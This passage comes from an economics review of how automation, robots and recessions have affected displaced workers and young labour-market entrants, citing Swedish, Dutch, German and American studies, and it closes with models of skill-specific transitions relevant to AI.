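The two estimates also cover different lengths of time. To express the closure figures as a loss over a career, suppose the shortfall shrinks evenly from 24% in the first year to 8% in the tenth, then stays at 8% for another 18 years. A worker would lose 1.6 years' pay in the first ten years and 1.44 in the next 18, a total of about three years' pay out of 28, or 11%. The table combines this estimate with invented figures for how many people lose their jobs and what happens to everyone else.

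| Share who lose their jobs | Loss to each of them | Loss to each of the rest | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 0 | 1.1% |
| 20% | 11% | 0 | 2.2% |
| 20% | 11% | 1% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 1% | 4.8% |
| 60% | 11% | 1% | 7.0% |
| 100% | 11% | – | 11% |

If one worker in five is displaced and has a career loss of 11%, and the rest lose nothing, the average loss for the occupation is about 2%. An average loss of 5% is harder to explain by job loss alone. Nearly half the workforce would have to be displaced, or each displaced worker would have to lose more, or pay would have to grow more slowly for people who kept their jobs.

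The 60% row describes a faster transition. Like Vipond, Edin and colleagues think that a slow pace protected existing workers. They warn that machine learning might replace occupations more quickly and reach professionals who have invested heavily in specialised skills. Either change could make the average loss larger than any in their records.

Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace 6–7% of American workers over a decade. If each of them ended up earning 10% less than they otherwise would have, average pay would be about 0.65% lower, not counting gains or losses to other workers.

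### Dutch firms that automated

Dutch data allow a smaller-scale test because firms in the Netherlands report their spending on outside automation services, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) identified years between 2000 and 2016 when a firm's spending on these services, as a share of its costs, was at least three times its usual level. They followed about 100,000 people who had worked at such a firm for at least three years when the spending jumped.

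Firms that automate tend to grow faster than firms that don't, which would distort a comparison of their workers. The economists therefore compared workers at automating firms with workers at firms whose own jump in automation came at least five years later, matching them by industry, year and previous earnings.

Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) found that the average worker at an automating firm lost 9% of one year's earnings over five years. In their 2020 draft, the total was 10%, and the yearly loss grew from 1% in the year of automation to 3% four years later. By then, these workers were leaving the firm at a rate of 12.5% a year, compared with 8.8% in the comparison group. Daily pay hardly changed for those in work, so the loss came mostly from days without a job. Unemployment and other benefits replaced about 15% of the lost earnings.

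The average Dutch loss of 9% of one year's earnings is 1.8% of earnings over five years. If workers who lost their jobs fared as badly as Swedes whose workplaces closed, each would lose about a year's pay over those five years. It would then be enough for one worker in eleven to lose a job because of automation to produce the Dutch average. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2023) note in an earlier version of the paper, *Automatic Reaction*, that automation displaces far fewer workers than mass layoffs do, and more gradually.

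Large investments in computers, as opposed to automation services, caused no measurable loss of earnings. Firms often buy computers to replace older ones or to equip staff they intend to keep, so this finding is weak evidence about software that takes over a job.

An average across a firm can also hide opposite effects on its staff. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, studied Dutch firms that adopted robots between 2009 and 2020. Manual workers whose tasks were routine or replaceable had lower earnings and employment, while indirectly affected colleagues gained. About half of each effect came from differences between workers, because the firms were already hiring people with higher earning potential before they adopted robots.

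### Age and the cost of losing a job

Older workers generally lose more earnings when they lose a job. Athey and colleagues found this at every level of schooling, and found that people with less schooling lost more at every age. Each difference was between 10 and 20 percentage points of earnings in the first year. People who had been with their employer longer also lost more. They had often worked their way up to a well-paid job or learned skills that were worth less elsewhere, and a closure sent them back to a lower position.

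Age only partly determined how much displaced workers lost, however. In almost every combination of age and schooling, a quarter of them lost more than 30% of their earnings and another quarter lost less than 15%. Much of this variation came from industry and place. The tenth of workers whom the economists predicted to do worst lost almost half their earnings, about eight times as much as the tenth predicted to do best. Using only two characteristics, the economists could best identify the hardest-hit workers by picking older people in routine occupations.

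The Dutch results by age, from the 2020 draft, show a similar pattern but are less precise. Workers aged 50 and over lost about 3.1% of their yearly earnings in each of the five years, compared with 1.3% for those in their forties and 1.9% for those in their thirties. The estimate for workers under 30 was 2.1%, but its margin of error was too wide to tell whether they did better or worse than the other age groups. Workers aged 50 and over were no more likely than younger colleagues to leave an automating firm, but they spent longer out of work afterwards.

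Four years after the automation, the share of workers in early retirement was 0.3 percentage points higher than in the comparison group, where it was about 1.7%, and the whole increase came from the oldest workers. People hired less than three years before the automation suffered no measurable loss, perhaps because they adapted more easily or because their employers had chosen them with the new system in mind.

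Age made less difference in the Swedish study of declining occupations. People who were 37 to 48 in 1985 lost about 6% of their later earnings in the broad comparison and 1.5% in the narrow one, much the same as those aged 25 to 36. They lost slightly more time in work, about half of it because they retired a little earlier. Those aged 49 to 60 lost less, since many had retired before their occupations shrank much. Older workers who would struggle to find another job can therefore avoid losses if the decline is slow enough.

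Generative AI may be affecting older workers too. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College (2026) finds that people near retirement hold jobs as exposed to it as those of mid-career workers. Using the Center's estimates, The Next Web's *AI is ending older workers’ careers early* reports that the predicted exit rate among older workers rose from 8.7% to 11.1% for computer programmers and from 9.9% to 12.1% for accountants and auditors. Some of these workers may have chosen to leave. Some research suggests that when personal computers spread, a number of older workers quit rather than adapt, while other research suggests that those comfortable with computers worked longer.

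Goldman Sachs economists Mei and Rindels are the most optimistic about young workers. They found that younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over ten years as other workers displaced by technology. These workers changed occupations more readily and moved into work that needed more analytical skill. Mei and Rindels therefore argue that past experience does not support the fear that AI will hit new graduates hardest.

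That conclusion is reasonable for a 28-year-old who loses a job, but it doesn't apply to a 22-year-old who can't find one and so never appears among the displaced. The Swedish and Dutch studies have similar limits, since Edin and colleagues left out anyone under 25, and the closure and automation figures cover people with at least three years in the job. Unlike the new graduate, the 28-year-old has experience to offer the next employer, which may be what allowed the young workers in Goldman's data to move up.

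A smaller percentage loss can add up to about as much over a lifetime if it lasts longer. A 55-year-old who earns 30% less until retiring at 65 loses three years' pay. A 30-year-old who earns 8% less and never catches up loses 2.8 years' pay by the same age. Mei and Rindels also found lasting effects among people displaced between 25 and 35, who accumulated less wealth, largely because they bought homes later, and were less likely to be married at any given age. Among the American telephone operators who stayed in work, the younger ones lost at least as much pay as the older ones.

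The small losses in the Swedish occupations may also have come partly at young people's expense. Edin and colleagues list reduced hiring among the reasons why existing workers lost so little. If an employer protected its typists' jobs by not recruiting, for example, the comparison leaves out the school-leavers it would otherwise have hired.

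## Young people entering work as robots and computers spread

In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) studied both new and existing workers in Germany. They found that industrial robots reduced the number of young people entering manufacturing, while extra jobs appeared in services. In the United States, young people also account for much of the decline in routine work, but more of them seem to have ended up in low-paid jobs or without work. Few studies have tracked the later earnings of young people who did not enter these jobs.

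### Industrial robots in Germany

Dauth and colleagues compared 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014, using social security records that cover nearly all private-sector employees. Nobody counted robots by county, so they predicted each county's exposure from its industries in 1994:

$$\text{exposure}_r = \sum_j \frac{E_{jr}}{E_r} \times \frac{\Delta R_j}{E_j}$$

Here $E_{jr}$ is the number of people working in industry $j$ in county $r$, $E_r$ is the county's total employment, and $\Delta R_j/E_j$ is the national increase in robots per worker in that industry. Car-making gained more than 100 robots per 1,000 workers, so a county with a fifth of its workers in car-making and the rest in industries without robots would have an exposure of more than 20 robots per 1,000 workers. A boom in a German industry could raise both its employment and its use of robots, so the economists based their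 main estimates on robot adoption in the same industries in seven other European countries.

Each robot reduced manufacturing employment by about 1.7 jobs and added about 2.0 jobs elsewhere, so total employment hardly changed. Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2022), in *Technology and jobs*, reviewed 127 studies and likewise found that new jobs generally made up for those that technology replaced. But a stable total can hide large differences between groups. The table breaks down the German change by where people had been in 1994. Figures are percentages of each sector's 1994 employment, for each additional robot per 1,000 workers.

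| Workers in 2014 | Manufacturing | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| In the sector in 1994, still at the same workplace | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| In the sector in 1994, now at another workplace in it | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| Started work after 1994 | −0.25 | +0.57 |
| Came from another sector or region, or had no job in 1994 | −0.14 | +0.24 |
| Total | −0.47 | +0.72 |

People who started work after 1994 account for just over half of the fall in manufacturing employment, and existing manufacturing workers for about a sixth. The estimates for entrants are uncertain. Neither the fall in manufacturing nor the rise elsewhere is quite significant at the 5% level under the more cautious of Dauth and colleagues' two margins of error. The fall in total manufacturing employment was also much smaller, and could have been due to chance, when they ended the comparison in 2007.

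Robots also diverted few young people from manufacturing. The average county gained 4.6 robots per 1,000 workers, which implies that manufacturing lost entrants equal to about 1.1% of its 1994 workforce. Manufacturing employed 28% of workers, and people who started after 1994 probably made up about half of all workers by 2014, which would mean that robots diverted roughly one entrant in 150. Even if each diverted entrant earned 15% less for life, their cohort would lose only about 0.1% of its earnings. The share diverted must have been much higher in car-making centres such as Wolfsburg and Ingolstadt.

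To study incumbents' pay, the economists followed about 720,000 manufacturing workers who were aged 22 to 44 in 1994 and had held their jobs for at least two years. They compared workers in an industry at the 75th percentile of robot adoption with workers in one at the 25th. Over the next 20 years, those in the industry that adopted more robots spent 171 more days with their original employer. Many moved to a different occupation there, often one with less routine work. In total, they earned less by 8.7% of one year's pay. This is less than half a per cent of 20 years' pay, and the difference could be due to chance. Machine operators lost more, about 41% of a year's pay, or 2% of their pay over the 20 years.

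### The decline of routine work in the United States

American routine work includes operating machines and much clerical work. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu (2017), in *Disappearing routine jobs*, studied its decline over 35 years. The share of people in routine jobs can fall because the groups that usually do them shrink, or because people in those groups become less likely to do them. Let $s_g$ be group $g$'s share of the population and $p_g$ the proportion of the group in routine jobs. The total change is then

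$$\Delta R = \sum_g \bar{p}_g\,\Delta s_g + \sum_g \bar{s}_g\,\Delta p_g$$

where a bar means the average of the first and last years. Suppose, with invented figures, that young men without a degree fall from 10% of the population to 8%, and that the proportion of them in routine jobs falls from 60% to 40%. Their contribution to routine employment drops from 6% of the population to 3.2%. Of that 2.8-point fall, 1 point comes from the group's smaller size and 1.8 points from its members' lower chance of doing routine work.

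Cortes and colleagues found that the second term explains most of the actual decline, and that a few groups account for most of it. In manual jobs these were mainly young and middle-aged men with little education, and in office jobs mainly young and middle-aged women with moderate education. *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2014) examined how people moved between jobs, unemployment and being outside the labour force, and found that changes among the young were the most important. A summary of the research, *The who and how of disappearing routine jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2014), reports that routine work shrank because fewer people moved into it, not because more people left.

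The same groups also account for a substantial part of the national rise in the number of people without work and the national growth in low-paid manual service jobs. This is the best evidence that many young Americans did not find an equally good alternative. However, it compares people of the same age and education at different dates and does not follow individuals, so it cannot show that people who missed out on factory jobs took service jobs instead. It may also exaggerate the harm, because as more young people went to college, those who still left education early may increasingly have been people with poorer prospects, whatever happened to routine work.

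Imports also closed American factories, so the decline does not measure the effect of technology alone. In Cortes and colleagues' economic model of the labour market, better automation alone could not reproduce both the change in occupations and the change in who was working.

### How protecting incumbents can shift losses to entrants

Unions may help explain why employers in the German and American findings adjusted by cutting recruitment. Huetsch (2024), in *Technological Change and Unions*, argues that unions make dismissals expensive, so unionised employers shrink by hiring fewer beginners. In an invented example, a city has 4,000 machine operators, 100 at each age from 20 to 59, and will need only 3,600 in ten years. If employers can dismiss people freely, they might cut every age group by a tenth, leaving 900 operators under 30, still a quarter of the total. If they can't dismiss anyone,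 they can hire only 60 beginners a year instead of 100, leaving 600 operators under 30, or a sixth of the total.

Employers who expect more automation later have a reason to cut hiring early, so that they will have fewer workers to dismiss. Unions can strengthen that reason by making dismissal harder, and so can speed up the decline of an occupation even while they protect the people in it.

Huetsch tested this on routine manual workers in American metropolitan areas, comparing an area at the 10th percentile of union coverage with one at the 90th, where coverage was 29 percentage points higher. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of these workers who were under 30 fell by 4 points more in the more unionised area, or about 11% of its 1980 level. The under-30s' pay fell by about 6 points relative to that of workers over 30, and 9 points relative to that of workers over 50. Routine manual work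 overall also declined faster in the more unionised area during the 1980s, but the decline in less unionised areas had mostly caught up by 2019.

The gap in relative pay had disappeared by 2010, but this does not show that the affected workers recovered, because the workers under 30 in 2010 were different people. Those who had been under 30 in 1990 now belonged to the older group, and if their pay had remained low, it would have reduced that group's average and helped to close the gap. In more unionised areas, the shortage of routine manual workers was greatest among people under 30 in 1990 and among people under 50 in 2010, so the cohort that missed out in the 1980s seems never to have entered this work in normal numbers. Its members may have found better work, but Huetsch has no earnings data that follow them individually.

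Unions may not have caused all of these differences between areas. Huetsch controlled for each area's mix of industries and its exposure to robots, but heavily unionised industries such as steel also suffered badly in the recession of the early 1980s. American union contracts often require employers to lay off the newest workers first, which would age a workforce because young employees lost their jobs, as well as because fewer young people were hired.

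Huetsch also built a model to estimate the lifetime cost of automation. In an area with few union members, routine workers who had started in the 1970s would have given up as much as 10% of their lifetime consumption to avoid automation, and those who entered routine work during the transition would have given up as much as 7%. Strong unions reduced the cost to the earlier group by up to 4% of lifetime consumption but raised the cost to entrants by up to 2%. Entrants lose less because they can choose another occupation, but as more of them do so, pay in those occupations falls too.

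The German evidence only partly fits this account. Dauth and colleagues found that robots increased job stability about twice as much in regions with high union membership as in regions with low membership. But the estimated fall in entrants to manufacturing was smaller in the highly unionised regions, at 0.13 compared with 0.42, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Entrants bore just over half of the total loss in both groups of regions. German unions may have limited the total loss as well as protecting their members.

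*Unions and Automation Risk* reports that automation can lead employers to hire more junior and unskilled production workers, but that unions cancel out this increase. *Organized Labor Versus Robots* (2025) shows that existing workers at German plants were less likely to leave during automation if the plant had a works council, an elected body that represents staff. Protection for existing workers is therefore well established, but whether it harms new entrants is less certain.

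### Where the diverted entrants ended up

Some young Germans seem to have moved into better work by studying longer. Dauth and colleagues found that, for each additional robot per 1,000 workers, the share of workers aged 30 or under with a university degree rose by 0.11 percentage points and the share with an apprenticeship qualification fell by 0.09 points. This amounts to 0.8 points more graduates and 0.7 points fewer former apprentices in a county at the 90th percentile of robot exposure than in one at the 10th. Young workers' jobs also involved more analysis and less routine work.

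The change is small, and it was measured among young people who had jobs in a county, not everyone who grew up there. Graduates moving in for work would produce the same result. Longer study also means lost earnings, so someone who gives up three years of a 40-year career to take a degree needs to earn about 8% more in the remaining years to break even, before counting fees. Germans probably gave up less, because apprentices also spend several years training on low pay.

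According to Cortes and colleagues, the people who most clearly moved up in the United States were more educated women who had been doing routine office work. Like the Norwegian women who left dairy farms, they had better jobs to move into.

A second group of young Germans probably found service jobs about as good as the factory jobs they missed, but nobody has shown this directly. Nearly nine-tenths of the growth outside manufacturing was in services to other businesses. These range from information technology to cleaning and security, so a would-be machinist may have gained by becoming a computer technician or lost by becoming a security guard. Average pay outside manufacturing rose slightly in counties with more robots, but that average includes older workers and newcomers from other regions.

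Young American men with little education seem the most likely to have ended up with worse jobs or none. In Germany, some young men already in routine jobs also lost earnings. In *Missing Routine Work*, Duncombe (2024) studied West Germans between 1975 and 1989, as computer-controlled machines spread through factories. She compared workers by how much routine manual work their 1979 occupations involved. A 19-percentage-point higher share of routine manual tasks, the difference between a locksmith and a welder, reduced yearly earnings in the 1980s by about 4% for men aged 25 to 30 at the start and by about 1% for men aged 45 to 50.

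This reverses the usual pattern after a job loss, when older workers lose more. Men in their late twenties may have had more future pay rises to lose, because they would normally have been moving into better-paid work. The youngest women showed no similar loss, though Duncombe warns that part-time work and weaker records make the results for women less reliable.

Duncombe's decade of earnings records shows that the harm was more than a brief interruption, but it is too short to show whether the harm lasted for a career. The records also concern young people already in the occupation. For those who never got in, even the 20-year German comparison gives only their sector of work in 2014, so it can't distinguish people who lost 10% of their earnings for five years from those who lost 10% for 20 years.

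### Children of the affected workers

The longest records of young people's later earnings come from studies that group them by their parents' work. Heyman and Olsson (2022), in *Long-Run Effects of Technological Change*, studied Swedes who were 7 to 15 years old in 1990. They compared children whose parents worked in industries that adopted many robots over the following years with those whose parents worked in industries that adopted few. They matched about 83,000 parents in each group by occupational exposure, earnings, age, sex, education and type of employer. They measured the children's incomes in 2015–19, when they were 38 on average.

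Children of parents in the more robotised industries were less likely to rise above their parents' position in the income distribution, but only if robots could do the parents' own tasks. This contrast strengthens the case that robots were responsible, since a general slump in an industry would probably have hurt its other workers' children too. The results were in the same direction when Heyman and Olsson compared firms by their imports of automation equipment, and when they used robot adoption abroad to predict adoption in Sweden.

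The harm was confined to low-income families. Their children had lower school grades, were less likely to go to university, and later earned less and were more likely to be unemployed. Poorer parents in exposed jobs had lost earnings and relied more on benefits and sick leave, while the highest-income parents had not. Heyman and Olsson conclude that the main cause was financial strain at home. Some of these children also started work while robots were spreading, so fewer openings for new workers may have played a part. But children's tendency to enter their parents' occupation or industry could not explain why only poorer families suffered.

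The American evidence is weaker because it compares places. *Industrial automation and intergenerational income mobility in the United States* (Berger and Engzell, 2022) studied people born in the early 1980s in 722 local labour markets and ranked incomes from the 1st to the 100th percentile. In areas with one standard deviation more exposure to robots, children from the bottom half of the income ranking ended up, on average, 0.9 to 1.5 ranks lower as adults. This is about a tenth of the gap between Charlotte, one of the worst American cities for upward mobility, and San Jose, one of the best. The losses were largest among sons from poor families.

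To separate the effects of childhood from those of the local job market, Berger and Engzell compared children who had moved into the same area at different ages. They could expect the same job prospects there as adults, but the harm to their incomes was greater if they had spent more of their childhood in an area with many robots. The study measured incomes at age 26, which is too early to show a loss over a career.

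Berger and Engzell also used European robot adoption to reduce the influence of local conditions. But they observed only one generation, so they could not check whether poor children in the same places were already doing worse before robots arrived. The most exposed areas were in the Rust Belt, which was also losing industry for other reasons. *Hollowing Out of Opportunity* compares places in a similar way and also finds less upward mobility in American areas more exposed to automation.

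Not every kind of automation has had this effect. Heyman and Olsson cite a 2025 study by Arntz and colleagues, who found that computer-controlled tools in Germany improved the wages and job prospects of children from low-income families.

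## What graduating into a recession shows, and where the comparison fails

Few studies of technology follow the people who never got into an occupation. Recessions are easier to study because a slump affects nearly everyone who finishes education in a given place and year, so economists can track the whole group for decades. They find that people who start work in a recession usually take 10 to 15 years to recover their lost earnings. Sperling and Waldman use this finding when they warn of scarring from AI. Whether it applies to a technology depends on why the losses last and why they eventually fade.

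### Three studies of unlucky entrants

Kahn (2010), in *The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college*, followed white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989, which included the deep recession of the early 1980s. Because students may delay graduating during a slump, she also used their year of birth to predict when they would normally have finished. Yale Alumni Magazine's *When the bad times roll* reports that each extra percentage point of national unemployment at graduation lowered wages by 6–8% in the first year and by 2.5% after 15 years. Men who graduated when unemployment was higher were in lower-level occupations, but they worked as much as those who graduated when it was lower.

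Comparing graduation years across a whole country can confuse the recession with anything else that changed at the time. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) therefore compared Canadian college graduates who faced different unemployment rates in different provinces. Schwandt and von Wachter (2018), in *Unlucky Cohorts*, extended the approach to everyone who started work in the United States between 1976 and 2015, with or without a degree. In simplified form, they estimated

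$$\ln y_{s,g,t} = \gamma_e + \beta_e U_{s,g} + \lambda_s + \mu_g + \theta_t$$

where $y$ is the average yearly earnings in calendar year $t$ of people who entered work in state $s$ in year $g$, and $e$ is the number of years since they entered. $U_{s,g}$ is the state's unemployment rate when they started, and $\gamma_e$ captures the usual rise in pay with experience. The last three terms remove general differences between states, entry years and calendar years. That leaves $\beta_e$, the effect of one extra point of unemployment at entry on earnings $e$ years later.

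The American surveys don't record where or when people first looked for work. Schwandt and von Wachter assumed that each person started in the state where they now lived, at the age when their schooling would normally have ended. As a check, they calculated the unemployment rate that people born in each state and year would have faced if those people had moved between states and stayed in education at average rates. This gave very similar results, so neither moving away from a slump nor staying in education to avoid it explains the losses.

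| Study | Entrants | Initial loss per point of unemployment | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn | White male American graduates, 1979–89 | 6–8% of wages | Still 2.5% after 15 years |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Canadian college graduates | About 2% of earnings | About 10 years |
| Schwandt and von Wachter | All American entrants, 1976–2015 | 3.8% of earnings | About 10 years |

Estimates based on comparing states leave out any harm that all states share equally. Applying them to a national recession therefore assumes that a rise in unemployment does the same harm when it happens everywhere as when it happens in only some states.

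### The size of the loss

Schwandt and von Wachter estimate that when unemployment rises by three points, as in a typical recession, people entering the labor market earn 11% less at first and 2.6% less after ten years. The losses add up to about 60% of one year's average pay, or 1.5% of earnings over a 40-year career. If losses grow in proportion to unemployment, a severe recession with a five-point rise would reduce career earnings by 2.5%. Discounting future earnings would raise both career percentages because the losses are concentrated early. The true losses may also be somewhat larger because the estimates leave out people who earned nothing all year.

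A 1.5% loss is far below the 7.5% at which it seemed fair to call a loss generational. Starting work in a recession year is also common. Schwandt and von Wachter calculate that more than 30% of American workers aged 25 to 54 in 2019, or 46 million people, had done so.

The losses vary widely between groups. In von Wachter's 2020 review, *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults*, entrants as a whole lose 9% of their discounted earnings over the first ten years when unemployment rises by five percentage points. College graduates lose 5%, non-white entrants 11% and the least educated 13%. Among the Canadian graduates, those whose college and subject predicted high pay soon recovered, while some of those with the lowest predicted pay never did.

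Total family income fell by about half as much as earnings, partly because more of the poorer entrants received government food assistance. Unemployment insurance did little for them because many had not worked long enough to qualify.

### Middle age

The recovery after 10 to 15 years may not be permanent. *Socioeconomic Decline and Death* (Schwandt and von Wachter, 2020) studied Americans who came of age during the recession of the early 1980s. In middle age, they again earned less than cohorts who came of age in better times, although they worked more. Their death rate was also higher from their late thirties, and the gap widened up to age 50. The extra deaths came from heart disease, lung cancer, liver disease and drug overdoses. *Life-Cycle Impacts of Graduating in a Recession* (Schwandt and von Wachter, 2023) also reports more disability, fewer marriages and fewer children.

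The method resembles the one used for early earnings, but the evidence on deaths comes mainly from a single deep recession, because people who entered the labor market in later recessions were still too young. It is also unclear how much of the later fall in earnings results from poor health and how much from a weaker career. Even so, a study that stopped at year 15, when earnings had caught up, would have missed some of the most serious harm.

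### A temporary effect and a lasting one

Rothstein (2020), in *The Lost Generation?*, examined whether Americans who graduated after the recession of 2007–09 had suffered lasting damage. He used surveys from 1979 to 2019 of college graduates aged 22 to 40, and treated their employment rate as the sum of an age effect, a calendar-year effect and a cohort effect. Because these three effects can't all be separated, he assumed that the cohort effect was the same for those entering in 1984 and 2000. He could therefore measure breaks from the earlier trend across cohorts, but not the trend itself.

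He then let high unemployment at entry have a different effect in each two-year age band from 22–23 to 30–31. These age-specific effects capture harm that fades, while lasting harm goes into the cohort effect, which is the same at every age up to 40. He also let current unemployment affect young workers more than older ones, since a 24-year-old may be out of work because jobs are scarce now rather than because they were scarce two years ago.

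The harm to wages was temporary. Each extra percentage point of unemployment when graduates entered the labor market reduced their wages by about 1.1% at ages 22–23, and the effect was close to zero by age 30. This pattern explains all of the 2% dip in 2009 entrants' wages.

Most of the early harm to employment came from young people's sensitivity to current economic conditions, but a small part was permanent. Each extra point of unemployment at entry lowered a cohort's employment rate by about 0.07 percentage points at every age. After a five-point rise in unemployment, that adds up to three or four weeks of lost work per person by age 40. Earlier studies could not have detected this permanent loss because they included cohort effects only as a control.

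Rothstein also found a much larger fall in employment that the recession did not explain. Employment began to drop below its earlier trend among people who entered the labor market around 2005, before the recession, and kept dropping among those who entered during the recovery. The 2010 entrants were 1.6 percentage points below the rate expected from past recessions. The 2017 entrants, who started when unemployment was low, were 5 points below it, though he had only three years of data on them.

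Rothstein thinks technology is an unlikely cause, because recent graduates should have up-to-date skills. But such skills don't protect people who are never hired, and when machines reduced the need for bootmakers in England or factory workers in Germany, much of the adjustment came from employers taking on fewer beginners. Still, Rothstein's figures contain no direct evidence that technology was responsible. They do show how easily people can blame a cohort's troubles on the most visible event of the time. Judging by past recessions, the downturn would account for only about half of the fall in employment among the 2009–12 entrants.

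### Who graduates in a recession, and what happens next

The make-up of a graduating class also changes with the economy. When jobs are scarce, more school-leavers go to college, including some with weaker grades who would otherwise have gone straight to work. Pavlova (2026), in *Graduates in a Cycle*, therefore grouped American graduates by whether unemployment was low or high when they enrolled. In the low-unemployment group, each extra percentage point of unemployment at graduation reduced initial earnings by 1.7%, and the effect disappeared within three years. In the high-unemployment group, the initial reduction was 2.8%, and the effect lasted more than a decade.

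If Pavlova is right, the typical graduate recovers much sooner than the 10 to 15 years usually cited. But Pavlova's explanation can't account for the losses among all American entrants. Schwandt and von Wachter checked their results by comparing everyone born in the United States by state and year of birth, whatever their education, so a shift of people from work into college would not change who was in the comparison.

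Pavlova also finds that the job market in the years after graduation matters more than the market in the graduation year. Once she accounts for the later years, the effect of the graduation year is no longer statistically significant. Von Wachter's review concludes the opposite, that the first exposure to a weak market alone causes most of the lasting damage. The effects of the first year and later years are hard to separate because unemployment in one year is usually close to unemployment in the next. The disagreement matters for AI because beginners may still face the technology, probably in a better form, three years later.

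### Why a bad start lasts

In their first ten years of work, Americans have seven employers on average, and their hourly pay rises by about 60%. Much of that rise comes from moving to firms that pay better. In a recession those firms cut hiring, so new graduates start at smaller firms that pay less.

Oreopoulos and colleagues could trace how Canadian graduates recovered because their records linked workers to employers. Those who graduated in a recession changed jobs more often than usual and, after about five years, were working for employers of normal quality. Their pay then kept catching up while they stayed at the same firm, because they had joined it later than others and had less experience there.

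Some graduates stop changing jobs before they reach a better employer. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that changing jobs becomes harder with time, perhaps because people marry, have children and buy homes. Graduates with good prospects receive better offers before moving becomes too hard, which would explain why they recover first.

People in lower-level jobs also miss out on practice at the work they trained for. As Kahn told Yale Alumni Magazine, "When you eventually go back into your field, you're behind." According to von Wachter, a European study found that people who entered work in bad times later had lower general skills. A late start can hurt them again in the next downturn if employers lay off their most recent hires, which may be one reason earnings fall behind again in middle age.

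### If the jobs do not come back

Graduates' recovery in Canada depended on good employers hiring again, which may not happen if AI has taken over beginners' tasks. A graduate who takes a worse job while waiting for openings in their intended occupation could then wait indefinitely, and one who stays in education to sit out the slump may find even fewer openings on leaving.

Being shut out briefly can divert a career. Paul Oyer, an economist whose work von Wachter reviews, studied Stanford business graduates and people with doctorates in economics. Business graduates who finished in bad years were less likely to enter investment banking, and economists who finished in bad years were less likely to enter academic work. These differences were permanent, even though both occupations survived. But many of the business graduates became consultants, a well-paid occupation.

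A recession reduces hiring in most occupations at once, so a technology may do less harm than a recession if other occupations are still hiring. Dial telephones removed one kind of job while offices were hiring typists, and young women's employment fell mainly where the Depression had also weakened other employers. Similarly, von Wachter and Stefan Bender found that when German firms did not keep apprentices on after training, the apprentices' earnings losses faded after about five years, sooner than the losses of most people who enter work in a recession.

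The table compares these possibilities. The first row uses Schwandt and von Wachter's estimate for a three-point rise in unemployment. The other rows are invented examples with no discounting and constant pay over 40 years.

| What happens | Share of cohort affected | Lifetime loss to each person affected | Loss to the cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical recession | Nearly all | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| An occupation closes, and those diverted earn 15% less for 10 years | 10% | 3.75% | 0.375% |
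| An occupation closes, and those diverted earn 15% less for life | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| A technology cuts all entrants' pay by 11% for life | All | 11% | 11% |

In this example, a typical recession and the permanent closure of one occupation cost the cohort the same amount, but in the second case a tenth of its members bear the whole loss. The cohort's average loss could therefore be no larger than after an ordinary recession, even though some people lost six years' pay. In the last row, losses are as widespread as in a recession but permanent, as when a machine replaces an occupation. The recession studies do not show that AI will have this effect, but it is roughly what the most pessimistic forecasts imply.

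Advance warning could reduce the losses to later cohorts. Students who graduated in 2009 had chosen their subjects before the slump and had little time to change them. When a technology spreads over decades, people can train for other work, as many young Americans did when they avoided jobs driving horse teams. Warning is little help to students already halfway through a degree, or to anyone if the technology changes faster than people can finish one.

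AI may also change who loses most. In recessions, college graduates lose less than other entrants, partly because they can move up quickly once good employers start hiring again. If AI takes over beginners' work at those employers, graduates could lose that advantage. A school-leaver who trains as an electrician might then recover from a bad start sooner than a graduate who had hoped to become a lawyer.

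## Models of how lost entry could become a lasting loss

No past technology took over beginners' work in most office occupations within a few years, so historians have no record of what happens to people who start work at such a time. Economists can instead model the case by starting from stated assumptions, such as that beginners learn only from experienced colleagues, and working out what follows for jobs, pay and output. Modeling can reveal consequences that are hard to see by intuition, but it can't show that the assumptions are true. Five recent models differ on who loses, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about how people acquire skills and how quickly they can change jobs.

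### Skills that only newcomers acquire

Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (*Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, 2024) asked why American workers moved quickly into the jobs favoured by some new technologies and slowly into those favoured by others. They compared the manufacturing innovations of the early twentieth century, such as electric power and assembly lines, with the computers and communications technology that spread after 1980.

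After 1900, manufacturing occupations grew quickly, and older men moved into them almost as readily as younger ones. The response among men aged 16 to 29 was only 21% larger than among men aged 30 to 64. After 1980, relative pay in computer-intensive occupations rose within a decade, but their relative employment did not grow until after 2000. Slow growth in demand for these workers would not explain this delay, because their pay would have risen slowly too. Nearly all of the employment growth came from younger men, whose response was 124% larger than that of older men.

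Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to skill specificity, meaning how little a worker's existing skills are worth in the growing occupations. Tasks in computer-intensive occupations differed sharply from those in the rest of the economy in 1980, while manufacturing tasks in 1900 did not. The comparison is rough because they had to apply modern ratings of each occupation's tasks to both periods.

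In their model, a transition with very specific skills goes through four steps:

1. A technology makes one kind of work more productive, and employers want more people to do it.
2. Experienced workers elsewhere lack the skills, so few of them move, and employers bid up the pay.
3. People choosing a first career see that the pay will stay high for years, and train for the work.
4. As older workers retire and newly trained people replace them, employment in the growing work slowly rises and its pay advantage shrinks.

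The size of the pay rise in the second step depends on how easily people can move. Let $\Delta A$ be the rise in productivity, $\sigma$ how easily producers can substitute one kind of work for the other, and $\eta$ how readily people already at work switch when relative pay changes. The immediate rise in relative pay is then approximately

$$\Delta w = \frac{(\sigma - 1)\,\Delta A}{\sigma + \eta}$$

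Adão and colleagues set $\sigma$ at 3. If nobody can switch ($\eta = 0$), a 10% productivity gain raises relative pay by 6.7%. If $\eta = 3$, relative pay rises by only 3.3%, and relative employment in the favoured work immediately grows by 10%.

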